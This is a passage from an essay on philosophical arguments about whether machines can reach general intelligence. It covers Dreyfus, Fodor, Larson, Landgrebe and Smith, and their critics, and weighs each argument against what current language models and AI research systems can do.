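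The remaining proposal, Wheeler's, uses special-purpose mechanisms for activity within a context and systems like GasNets for movement between contexts. Wheeler accepts that internal representations don't explain systems like GasNets well, but he allows the special-purpose mechanisms to use them. Dreyfus objected that people who are coping skilfully don't use representations at all, and that by allowing them Wheeler had misread Heidegger and gone wrong on the frame problem. Wheeler seems to have the better argument here. A mechanism with only a few representations, all for one task, has no large store to search. Dreyfus's regress begins when a system must choose among a great many representations, which Wheeler's proposal doesn't require.

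Dreyfus preferred the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley who studied rabbits. Freeman recorded electrical activity across the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smells. When a rabbit inhaled a familiar smell, activity across the whole bulb settled into a characteristic pattern. The pattern depended on the smell's meaning to the rabbit as well as its chemistry, so it changed if the smell began to signal something different. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for the old ones changed too.

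Freeman explained this with attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into. A toy equation shows the idea:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + a$$

With *a* = 0, any positive starting value of *x* moves towards 1 and any negative one towards −1, so the system sorts starting values into two classes without comparing them with stored examples. If learning raises *a* to 0.2, the attractors shift to about 1.09 and −0.88, and the boundary between the classes moves from 0 to about −0.21. This single change adjusts both classes and the boundary, and no rule has to list what to update. Freeman's model has far more dimensions, but it appealed to Dreyfus for roughly this reason. When a hungry rabbit finds food, certain connections strengthen, and its whole repertoire adjusts to what now matters without anything having to select the relevant facts from a store.

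Dreyfus did not think Freeman had shown how to build a machine with human intelligence. Telling carrots from danger by smell is much simpler than understanding a birthday party. He concluded that making things matter to a machine as they do to people would also require a model of a body very much like a human one, with human needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving, and with a cultural background. He thought nobody had a realistic prospect of providing all this. His conclusion casts serious doubt on whether such a machine will be built but does not prove that it is impossible, and it depends on the premise that a machine could not learn what is relevant to people in any other way.

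### What LLMs learned without a body

Dreyfus died in 2017, the year in which researchers at Google described the transformer, the type of network behind current LLMs. A transformer calculates how much each piece of a text should affect its processing of every other piece it takes into account. For each piece the network computes two lists of *d* numbers, a "query" *q* and a "key" *k*, and the weight that piece *i* gives to piece *j* is

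$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the pieces in view, so the weights add up to 1. Because the queries and keys depend on the surrounding text, the word "pen" can draw mostly on "nursery" in one passage and on "spy" in another. No programmer writes a rule for either case. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries and keys until the network predicts text well.

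An LLM's general knowledge is also spread over billions of learned numbers rather than stored as separate facts. In the simplest designs, the network uses all of these numbers at every step and performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each. A model with 100 billion numbers therefore performs about 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it processes, whether the question is about a jockey's age or goldenrod. Modern processors do this in a fraction of a second. Dreyfus's dilemma, that a program must either examine every fact or exclude some that might matter, does not apply to a network like this.

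Current LLMs handle his examples easily. The examples are well known and may have appeared in the training text, but the models also handle new variations. If a user mentions that a horse panics at the sound of trumpets and that the racecourse has hired a brass band, a good chatbot will identify the problem without a hint.

The success of LLMs where explicit rules had failed supports Dreyfus on one point, but it counts heavily against him on others. LLMs run on digital computers, not on machines "of an entirely different sort", and they learned a great deal about what matters to people without hunger, injury or a childhood. They also suggest an answer to who decides which generalisation is right. During most of the training, the correct continuation of a text is whatever its human author wrote next. Millions of writers therefore set the standard together without intending to, and developers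 then refine it with people's ratings of the model's answers. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus had considered only a standard that the designer builds in or that the network acquires through a humanlike life.

A defender of Dreyfus can reply that LLMs learned what is relevant from writers who had bodies. This is true and may explain why the training works. But Dreyfus had argued that the machine itself would need a model of a human body, and LLMs have picked out what is relevant in a wide range of subjects without one. People also learn from books what matters in places they have never been, although they start with some experience of their own.

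A more promising argument is that writers leave out what everyone takes for granted. Hardly anyone writes, for example, that party guests do not eat the wrapping paper. An LLM can infer much of this from what people do write, but text is probably a poor guide to how a clutch feels or how hard one can pull on a stuck drawer. If so, a machine may need a body to learn some practical skills, but not necessarily human hunger or a human upbringing.

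Some readers of Heidegger would say that none of this addresses the main point, because nothing matters to an LLM, however well it tracks what matters to people. They may be right that nothing does, but Williams's distinction between an ability and the experience that accompanies it in people still applies. A bettor who wants to know whether the brass band will affect the race needs a sound answer, and a program can give one without caring who wins.

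## Fodor and Larson: inference to the best explanation

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor shared Dreyfus's doubts about relevance, although he had spent decades defending the idea that human thinking is computation. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor (2000) calls the computational theory of mind "by far the best theory of cognition that we've got", but says he never supposed that it explained more than a fragment of the mind. Abduction, reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it, puzzled him most. Suppose a woman comes down to breakfast and finds the turkey gone. Nothing she can see proves who took it, but she soon has a good guess, and almost anything she knows might help her reach it.

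Fodor was writing about the human mind. He remarks that people generally took AI to be engineering rather than science, so a machine that found good explanations by some inhuman method would not refute him. Two decades later, the computer scientist Erik Larson used abduction to argue against expecting artificial general intelligence.

### Isotropic and Quinean

On the computational theory, thoughts are sentences in an inner language, and thinking consists of operations that respond only to their syntax. A sentence's syntax is the symbols it contains and their arrangement. For example, a mechanism can derive "the dog sleeps in the kitchen" from "if the flatmate is away, the dog sleeps in the kitchen" and "the flatmate is away" by matching shapes, without knowing anything about dogs. Syntax is local, because a sentence has the same syntax wherever it occurs, just as a word keeps its spelling.

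In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that this account fits perception and the parsing of sentences. He attributed these to modules, mechanisms that can use only the information in their own databases. A visual illusion persists even when the viewer knows it is an illusion, which suggests that some part of vision cannot use that knowledge. But people also have "central" processes for deciding what to believe and what to do, and Fodor thought these work differently.

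Fodor called belief formation isotropic, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Dietrich and Fields (1995) quote his phrase "our botany constrains our astronomy" in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a longer example in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), a reply to Fodor. Someone's definition of art may depend on whether every culture has art, which may depend on how old art is, which may depend on radiocarbon dates for cave paintings. A discovery about radioactive decay could therefore change what that person counts as art.

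Fodor also called belief formation Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that a person's beliefs form an interconnected whole. Fodor meant that how well a hypothesis is supported depends on properties of the entire belief system. His main example is simplicity, and another is conservatism, the preference for giving up as little as possible of what one already believes. He took both features from the way scientists confirm theories, and assumed that individuals form beliefs in much the same way.

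### One belief and two theories

Fodor illustrates the difficulty with the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. In the missing turkey example, we can measure a theory's complexity, *C*, by counting the things it assumes beyond what the woman already knows. She knows that the dog normally sleeps shut in the flatmate's room, but sleeps in the kitchen when he is away.

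Her first theory, *F*, is that the flatmate took the turkey, which is one assumption. Her other theory, *D*, needs two: the dog took the turkey, and it had got out of the flatmate's room. Then she learns *b*, that the flatmate was away last night. Theory *F* now also has to assume that he came back unnoticed, while theory *D* no longer needs the escape from his room. So

$$C(F+b)-C(F) = 2-1 = +1, \qquad C(D+b)-C(D) = 1-2 = -1$$

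The sentence "the flatmate was away last night" has the same syntax in both cases, yet it complicates one theory and simplifies the other. Fodor infers that a belief's syntax cannot determine how the belief affects a theory's simplicity. People respond to simplicity when they decide what to believe, so he concludes that their thinking cannot consist entirely of operations on the syntax of individual thoughts.

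One way out is to treat a whole theory as a single long sentence, since its simplicity could then depend on its syntax. Fodor's answer is that the mechanism would have to take in an implausibly large amount at once, perhaps everything the person believes. This is a different argument. It allows that a computer could do the job in principle and says that the job would cost too much. The cost can certainly be high. If a system has to find the most coherent combination of 60 statements by accepting or rejecting each, there are

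$$2^{60} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}$$

combinations, and testing a billion of them per second would take more than 36 years.

Fodor sometimes claimed less than impossibility. He describes his conclusion as what forty years of research had taught. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, quotes an earlier reply in which Fodor says that explaining central processes is not impossible in principle but that "key ideas are missing". He advised cognitive scientists to leave abduction alone until someone had a good idea. But the argument from syntax has no premise about past failures. If it were sound, it would rule out the computational theory as a complete account of the mind however much research improved.

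### Does the argument from syntax defeat itself?

The most careful reply to it is *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, by Ludwig and Schneider (2008), who call it the globality argument. In a shortened form it runs:

1. What a belief contributes to the simplicity of a theory affects how people think.
2. If the computational theory is true, this contribution must come from a property that the belief keeps in every theory.
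3. Such a property can only raise or lower the complexity of every theory by the same amount.
4. In fact, the same belief affects some theories much more than others.
5. So the computational theory is false.

Ludwig and Schneider reject premise 3 because it confuses what someone adds with what results. A gram of matter makes almost no difference to the size of the Moon, but it might make an enormous difference to a star on the verge of collapse. It is the same gram in both cases. Likewise, the sentence about the flatmate's absence is the same in both theories of the missing turkey. It has different effects because one theory already contains a sentence in which he takes the turkey, and the other contains a sentence in which the dog gets out of his room. The change in complexity depends on both the belief and the theory:

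$$\Delta C = g(b, T)$$

With *b* fixed, the result can still vary with *T*, and nothing here requires more than the syntax of the sentences involved.

Fodor draws this distinction elsewhere in the book. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text makes an odd word count even and an even one odd, but he says that the sentence contributes the same thing each time, three words. He denies that simplicity works like this, but his definition implies that it does. He defines the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines, for any theory one adds it to, how much it complicates that theory. A property that does this for every theory cannot change from one theory to the next. This result, together with premise 4, which says that the effects of simplicity vary, contradicts premise 3, so Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating.

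They also try to repair it, in case Fodor just worded it badly. In the repaired version, a belief is simple in the same sense as a theory, and the simplicity of the parts adds up to the simplicity of the whole. Their counterexample uses shapes made of squares and measures complexity by the number of sides. Three squares arranged in an L have six sides. Adding a fourth square in the corner of the L makes a large square, which reduces the number of sides to four. Adding the same square to the side of a two-square bar makes an L, which raises the number from four to six. The added square has four sides in both cases, so complexity need not add up even when the parts and the whole are measured in the same way.

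This reply succeeds against the argument from syntax, but it does not show that the computational theory is true, which Ludwig and Schneider regard as a question for science. They expect the fixed properties of thoughts to explain such effects, because scientists have not so far needed basic laws about relational properties. For instance, Kepler's laws mention planets, but later physics explained them by laws that do not. The reply does not answer the practical argument, since *T* may include everything the woman believes, and some mechanism still has to find the sentences that matter. In *Yes, it does*, Schneider calls global properties a "non-problem" but accepts that finding what is relevant is a serious research issue, though she does not think it justifies Fodor's pessimism.

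Wilson adds that global properties such as simplicity and conservatism belong to the beliefs that people end up with, and a process need not share the properties of its product. A builder can make a round tower out of rectangular bricks. He also doubts that computation is local in Fodor's sense. Symbols for "*A*" and "if *A* then *B*" lead to "*B*" only in a system with a suitable rule, so what a symbol does in a computation always depends on the system around it.

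### How well people do it

The practical argument is only as strong as Fodor's account of what people can do. Pinker points out that most of Fodor's examples come from the history of science. Thousands of scientists work for centuries with mathematics, instruments and critics, and historians then leave out many of the mistakes, such as N-rays and cold fusion. Someone using common sense has one brain and a few seconds. Fodor replies that the structure of human cognition is most unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker rightly says that this misses the point, because he is contrasting one mind with a whole institution, not modern minds with older ones. His objection lowers the standard that a theory of the mind must meet, but it doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to think of each scientific hypothesis, and ordinary people do sometimes connect remote facts,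 as the woman does when the flatmate's absence makes her suspect the dog.

Dietrich and Fields argue that nothing could meet Fodor's standard. People usually discover only afterwards what was relevant to a hypothesis. Early in the twentieth century, biologists thought that Mendel's genetics was a rival to Darwin's theory of evolution, when it was the part that Darwin's theory was missing. A system that never overlooked relevant evidence would therefore have to check everything in the universe. It also couldn't update all its beliefs by going through a list, because people don't store most of their beliefs. Hardly anyone, for example, has considered whether there are horses on the Moon before being asked. Dietrich and Fields conclude that no physical system, including a computer or a person, could be fully isotropic and Quinean.

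Dietrich and Fields make Fodor's claim stronger than it has to be. Isotropy means that any belief *may* prove relevant, and a system could meet this condition while missing many relevant beliefs. But their argument does expose a weakness in his position. If people only approximate the ideal, a computer needs only to approximate it too. They suggest a "promiscuous" mechanism, which compares a new hypothesis with beliefs that resemble it only slightly, perhaps just in their wording. Many of the comparisons would be useless, but they would sometimes reveal a connection that nobody had thought to look for.

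Fodor considered whether people get by with heuristics, or rules of thumb, but like Wheeler he objected that they would still have to choose the right one. Suppose he is unsure whether to invest in potato futures, and Jones advises him to buy. He then has to decide how far to trust Jones, which again depends on all sorts of things he believes. Pinker answers that this assumes people choose reliably. In the dot-com bubble, many people bought shares because others were buying them, or because a brother-in-law or a confident stranger on the telephone had told them to. People may use whichever rule of thumb comes to mind and accept the losses.

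### Mechanisms that might do it

Pinker also accuses Fodor of equating computation with Turing machines, which nobody has proposed as a design for the brain. This is partly unfair, because Fodor cared about computation's sensitivity to syntax, not about the machine's tape. The objection also cannot settle what is possible in principle, since a Turing machine can imitate the alternatives Pinker prefers. But it is relevant to how much computation a task takes. For example, a search engine indexes the web beforehand, so it can find the most relevant page without rereading every page for each query.

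Pinker's preferred alternative is a constraint satisfaction network, in which each unit stands for a statement and links connect statements that support or conflict with one another. In a simple version, a unit *i* has the value *s* = 1 if the network accepts its statement and −1 if not. The network accepts a statement when

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j > 0$$

where the weight *w* of each link is positive for support and negative for conflict. Suppose that the fact that the turkey is gone supports "the flatmate took it" with weight 2 and "the dog took it" with weight 1, and that the two theories conflict with weight −2. The network starts by accepting the flatmate theory, whose total is 2 + 2 = 4, and rejecting the dog theory, whose total is 1 − 2 = −1.

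If we now add "the flatmate was away", with a link of −5 to the flatmate theory and 1 to the dog theory, the flatmate theory's total falls to 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 and the network rejects it. The dog theory's total then becomes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the network accepts it and settles. The network has moved to the most coherent set of beliefs. Coherence is a property of the whole set, and it has affected what the network accepts even though each unit only added up its own links.

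Such networks can also get stuck. If the link between the flatmate's absence and his guilt is −3 instead of −5, the flatmate's total is still 1 and the dog's is 0, so nothing changes. A set of beliefs can be scored by multiplying each link's weight by the values at its two ends and adding up the results. The old beliefs score −1, while blaming the dog would score 5. The network has missed the better explanation, much as people do when they cling to their first theory. Wilson makes a similar point about the philosopher Paul Thagard's models of coherence, which use approximations of this sort and so may miss the best answer. He knows of no evidence that people always find it.

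The example leaves out isotropy, because I chose the statements and links in advance. Pinker answers that ideas in a large network can activate one another through shared content. The idea of liquid mercury may activate the idea of water, which is liquid only at some temperatures, and this suggests that whether a metal is solid might also depend on its temperature. He admits that the simplest networks represent the logical structure of thoughts badly, but hopes that hybrids of networks and symbolic systems will do better.

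LLMs have since provided a different kind of working example, in which simple arithmetical steps make the processing of each word depend on the surrounding text. Fodor wrote that nobody had "the slightest idea" what kind of architecture could accommodate abduction. That is no longer true of machines, although whether human brains work similarly is a separate question.

### Dividing the problem into parts

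The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts Fodor's view that only modules could work fast enough. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he asks whether a mind made of modules could still think flexibly. He divides the problem into three tasks: combining ideas from different subjects, coming up with new ideas, and deciding which of them to believe.

In his account, language combines ideas from different modules. One module might produce "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another "The toy is by the blue wall." The language system can merge these into a sentence about a long blue wall. When the person silently says this sentence, the modules receive it as if someone else had spoken, and can draw further conclusions from it. New ideas come from a "supposer", which generates sentences from loose similarities. For example, a child might notice that a banana is shaped like a telephone,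 suppose that it is one, and pretend to call her grandmother.

Carruthers suggests that deciding what to believe grew out of deciding whether to believe other people. Someone who hears "Buffaloes are dangerous" can search memory under "buffaloes" and under "harmless things" for a conflict, without examining everything else. Very young children already reject "Fish live in trees", though they will reason from it in a game of pretend. Listeners also tend to settle on the first interpretation of a remark that gives them enough information for little effort. Carruthers thinks people could apply the same principle to sentences they say silently to themselves, and believe whichever is simplest and most informative.

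This last step is the least convincing. A sentence that takes little effort to understand may belong to a very complicated theory. "A ghost took the turkey" is short and highly informative, but most people would have to change their view of the world drastically to believe it. Carruthers offers only a sketch, and the search of memory would probably turn up some of the conflicts. But Fodor said nobody could explain the simplicity of a whole belief system, and Carruthers has replaced that property with a property of single sentences. His account of how ideas from different subjects combine is more successful, because it needs no central mechanism that surveys everything.

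### Revising conclusions without searching everything

Abduction is non-monotonic, since new information, such as the flatmate's absence, can overturn a conclusion. White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, argues that non-monotonicity does not require the reasoner to check every conclusion against every belief, and compares two ways for a program to reason about change.

The more common way is to assume that as little as possible changes. In a standard test case, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots. In the intended history, the shot kills the victim and empties the gun, which is two changes. But the rules also permit a history with only one change, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. A program that selects the history with the fewest changes therefore selects the wrong one. White concedes that this approach is probably open to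 Fodor's criticism, because it has to compare whole histories.

Norman McCain and Hudson Turner instead required every fact to have an explanation. Their system contains rules of the form

$$\varphi \triangleright \psi$$

which White reads as "φ explains ψ". That the gun was loaded a moment ago, and still is, counts as an explanation of its being loaded now. Nothing explains its becoming unloaded during the wait, so the system rules that history out. Adding a new rule can still overturn old conclusions, but only through the explanations that the rules provide. White proves a result about the form of proofs in his version of the system that makes an efficient search for them possible.

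He has shown that a program can revise its conclusions without treating everything as potentially relevant to everything else. But somebody first has to list the actions, facts and explanatory rules. The program helps a reasoner who already knows what might explain an unloaded gun, but not one who has to think of a new explanation.

### Larson's case against expecting AGI

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson (2021) argues that abduction is the heart of common sense and that nobody has a clue how to program it. He distinguishes it from two other kinds of reasoning. If everything on the top shelf belongs to the flatmate, and the turkey is on the top shelf, it follows by deduction that the turkey is his. If food left out overnight has disappeared ten times, induction suggests that it will disappear again. Abduction offers a reason, such as that the dog has learned to open the kitchen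 door. Its form is roughly

$$A \rightarrow C, \quad C, \quad \text{so perhaps } A$$

This inference is deductively invalid, because something other than *A* might have caused *C*. It is also not a generalisation from past cases, since the dog may never have opened the door before.

According to a review in The Wire Science, the main argument goes like this:

1. General intelligence requires abduction.
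2. Abduction cannot be reduced to deduction or induction.
3. Older, symbolic AI relies on deduction, and present machine learning relies on induction.
4. So today's AI systems cannot become generally intelligent, however well they do on narrow tasks.

An engineering success could refute Larson's conclusion but not Fodor's, because Larson's is about the methods engineers use. His conclusion also allows that a new method might work.

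The argument depends on what "abduction" means. A critical review published by the Independent Institute complains that researchers do not agree on what abduction is or how people use it, and that Larson treats the word as a catch-all for human intelligence. Pinker had made the same complaint about Fodor. If "abduction" means forming and choosing explanations, engineers can test whether a machine does it, but if it means whatever machines cannot yet do, premise 1 is safe but of no use to engineers.

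Premise 3 is the weakest. A machine-learning system learns by fitting many examples, which is a kind of induction, but how it was trained does not determine what kind of reasoning it can do afterwards. A person also learns to diagnose faults partly from examples, and may then explain a fault nobody has seen before. An LLM trained on text in which doctors, mechanics and detectives explain things could learn to produce explanations itself.

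Larson's treatment of earlier attempts has a similar problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers developed abductive logic programming, in which a program looks for assumptions that would explain an observation. Larson told TechTalks that these were only "reformulations of logic programming, which is a variant of deduction". Such programs were limited, since they chose among assumptions a programmer had listed. But if relying on fixed rules is enough to make a program's reasoning deductive, no program could count as abductive, whatever explanations it found.

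### Hypotheses from AI systems

Larson's everyday example in 2021 was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which often misunderstood people's requests. Current LLMs handle ordinary abduction much better. An LLM told about the turkey, the dog's sleeping arrangements and the flatmate's trip will readily identify the dog as the likely culprit. Science is a harder test, because the right hypothesis may be one nobody has published.

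In February 2025 Google described its AI co-scientist, in which several agents based on its Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had recently found that certain pieces of mobile DNA reach many species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses to get into different hosts. Before publishing this, they asked the system how the DNA reaches so many species, and it ranked the same explanation first. Their earlier papers, which the system could use, already contained part of the answer. That makes the step smaller, but human scientists also start from earlier papers.

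FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported a fuller cycle of forming and testing hypotheses in May 2025. It used its AI system, Robin, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed that a drug might help if it made certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris better, and suggested drugs to try. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the results, proposed further tests and identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a promising candidate. The evidence came from cells in a laboratory, so it does not show that the drug works in patients. But Robin revised its hypotheses in response to new data, which is a large part of what Larson said nobody knew how to program.

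The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances offers another kind of evidence, because finding a proof usually requires guesses about what might work, even though checking it is deduction. In all three cases, people chose the problem. Scientists often begin by noticing that something needs explaining, and these results are little evidence of how well AI systems do that.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, found a clear weakness in research ideas from an LLM. In earlier work, experts had judged such ideas to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. The new study randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers then assessed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell much further for the LLM's ideas than for the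 human ideas, which came out ahead on several measures. The experts who first read the LLM's ideas had not noticed that they were weaker than they looked. The LLM dated from 2024, so newer models may do better.

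## Landgrebe and Smith: minds as complex systems that cannot be modelled

Larson thought AI research was taking the wrong approach, but he left open whether another approach might lead to AGI. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think no approach can. Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, whatever software anyone invents. They think a machine with the general abilities of a crow is impossible for the same reasons.

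In a shortened form, their argument runs:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such models of complex systems.
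5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" mainly to mean mathematically impossible. Their example is the halting problem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Unlike Descartes, who placed the mind outside nature, they hold that everything, including conscious people, obeys the laws of physics.

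### How much depends on the definition

Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Under the second condition, it doesn't matter how the machine works. It might cope by methods quite unlike a brain's, so the conclusion depends heavily on step 2.

Landgrebe and Smith's earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), shows why step 2 seemed natural to them. It makes conversation a necessary condition of AGI and sets a demanding standard for it. The machine has to speak aloud, see the other person and do more than react to questions, and the other person should not have to make any special effort because it is a machine. The machine also needs the full range of human reactions, including misunderstandings and the slurred speech of a drunk. If AGI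 requires all this, a machine has to imitate people closely, and step 2 is nearly true by definition. But if an AGI only has to match people at intellectual tasks, it doesn't need slurred speech, and step 2 needs a separate argument.

Landgrebe and Smith do give a reason for starting from human beings. Some AI researchers had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, they point out, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons would be intelligent, since it can reproduce in a compost heap. This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't show that a machine must work as people do to match them.

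### Three properties that are supposed to defeat modelling

Landgrebe and Smith (2021) give the clearest account of step 4 in a short paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, which contrasts complex systems with "logic systems". They say that a logic system has a fixed set of variables, stable statistics and the same behaviour in different surroundings. All machines are logic systems in this sense, and the solar system is close to being one, because its planets would keep orbiting as before if it moved a few light weeks nearer to the next star. Complex systems, such as the weather, a conversation or a group of children in a playground, lack all three properties.

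In a complex system, the variables can change. A child who learns to swim can now vary in a new way, and a model with only the old variables cannot represent this. (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman make a related argument about organisms that find new uses for objects.) But whether the variables change depends on how one describes the system. The child gains a new skill but no new kind of particle, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that the choice of model determines the variables. A computer with fixed parts can also represent things for which its builder provided no variable. For example, it can store and use a description of a game that children invented this morning.

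The lack of stable statistics takes more explaining. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at one time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the failure of this with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average growth factor across many gamblers, and the typical factor for one gambler over a long time, are

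$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05, \qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a gambler who wins exactly half the rounds ends with 52 pence. A few extremely lucky people hold nearly all the money, so the average is a poor guide to any one gambler's result.

Machine learning normally assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing cases from a different distribution, so a low error on past data does not guarantee success. That is true, but a system can succeed without a guarantee. Their gamble is also a poor example of a system that cannot be modelled, because a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly. Someone who did not know its rule could learn it from one gambler's records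 by dividing the wealth after each round by the wealth before it. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. They also accept that complex systems contain many patterns that scientists can model, such as heartbeats and cycles of sleep.

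Context dependence is the property most familiar from Dreyfus. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no training data could adequately represent the situations a self-driving car may meet in San Francisco's dense traffic, such as a flock of birds flying low over the road just as a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian stumbling into the street in thick fog. Waymo nevertheless opened its driverless taxi service in San Francisco to the general public in 2024. Its cars keep to areas Waymo has mapped and can get advice from remote staff, so they are not general drivers. But they handle many traffic situations that nobody specified in advance.

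### Why conversation is their main example

Suppose Mary and Jack are talking. In the seventh round of their conversation, Mary says something that makes sense only in light of a remark from the third. It reminds Jack of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, and he mentions that experience in his answer. Landgrebe and Smith say that his answer is unexpected for Mary but perfectly coherent for Jack.

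They use the example to show that conversation lacks the Markov property, which a process has if its next state depends only on its present one. Many standard models of change over time assume this property. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that conversations vary too much for anyone to collect enough of them to train a machine. With 1,000 sensible remarks available at each turn, four turns already allow a trillion conversations. Another obstacle, they argue, is that the words leave out much of what people mean.

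The first obstacle is no longer serious. An LLM takes the whole conversation so far as input, up to some maximum length, so its next remark can depend on the third round as easily as on the seventh. The number of possible conversations matters only to a machine that has to store or encounter each one, like the table of responses that made Descartes's bet look safe. Neither the model nor Mary can predict what Jack will remember. Mary only has to understand his answer when she hears it and reply suitably.

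Landgrebe and Smith go further and call each remark "erratic", comparing it to the decay of a radioactive atom, which is unrelated to what came before. The comparison is strange because they have just called the reply coherent. It also does not support their conclusion, because physicists can model radioactive decay very accurately without predicting when a particular atom will decay. In the same paper, they list decay among the things that differential equations describe well.

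Their point about unspoken meaning is stronger. The right length for a pause differs between a remembrance dinner and a cocktail party, and someone who fiddles with a small object may be irritated or nervous. A written transcript omits most of this. But developers can train systems on sound and video too, so the problem is partly missing data. Landgrebe and Smith reply that each combination of words, gestures and setting is too rare to learn from, which again assumes that a machine cannot generalise.

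### Rapaport's critique and the reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who is also at Buffalo, objects to both step 2 and step 4. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes simulating a behaviour from emulating it. A machine simulates a behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Two people can put a pack of cards in order by different methods and end up with the same result. Rapaport thinks that AGI needs only this functional equivalence. There is no generic brain to copy in any case, and since people differ in intelligence, a machine has only to come within the human range. He treats it as an open research question whether computation can achieve this. (He is no enthusiast for LLMs, which he thinks only appear to understand.)

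Rapaport objects to step 4 by distinguishing two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, or that no method of modelling them could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but their evidence supports the first. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about complex systems. Instead, they survey existing methods and appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say concluded that the necessary advance would never come. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton could have said the same about the mathematics of motion.

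He also points out that every model, including whatever model of the world a person has, leaves things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would never take off. So a partial model might be necessary for an AGI as well as sufficient.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that Rapaport had misread them, because their argument does not involve *perfect* emulation. They say that nobody can model even a parrot looking for food in an unfamiliar place, so nobody knows how to emulate human intelligence at any level of exactness. They attribute this to the limits of human mathematical skill, which they think can capture only regularities. Rapaport had asked what turbulence, one of their standard examples, has to do with cognition. They answered that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of it. This shows that a brain contains turbulence, but not that a machine needs it to think.

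The reply makes step 4 harder to defend. If a rough emulation would be enough for AGI, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that nobody can obtain one that is good enough. Yet in 2026 they accept that complex systems have computable partial models, and they count LLMs among these models. Step 3 is also doubtful. In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith remark that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car or aeroplane tyre. Engineers still make reliable tyres, because they can test them.

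### Predicting the weather and producing weather

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison is useful for testing the inference from "nobody can predict this system exactly" to "no computer can do what it does".

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, then after *t* days an initial error *e*₀ becomes

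$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/2}$$

An error of 0.1 degrees would grow to 12.8 degrees after two weeks, and the forecast would be useless. The simulation would be wrong about which day it rains, but it would still get much of the general behaviour of weather right, including fronts, showers and cold winters.

If a second Earth differed from ours only by 0.1 degrees in the temperature over one field, its weather would soon diverge from ours. It would be a bad forecast of our weather, but it would still have weather. Similarly, an AGI has to behave as intelligently as people do, but it does not have to say what a particular person would have said at a particular time. People can't predict one another exactly either, and this does not make them less intelligent.

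The objection that simulated rain makes nobody wet matters for rain, and perhaps for consciousness, but it matters less for intellectual tasks, because their results are information. A simulated calculator gives the real sum, and Rapaport makes the same point about cognition in general.

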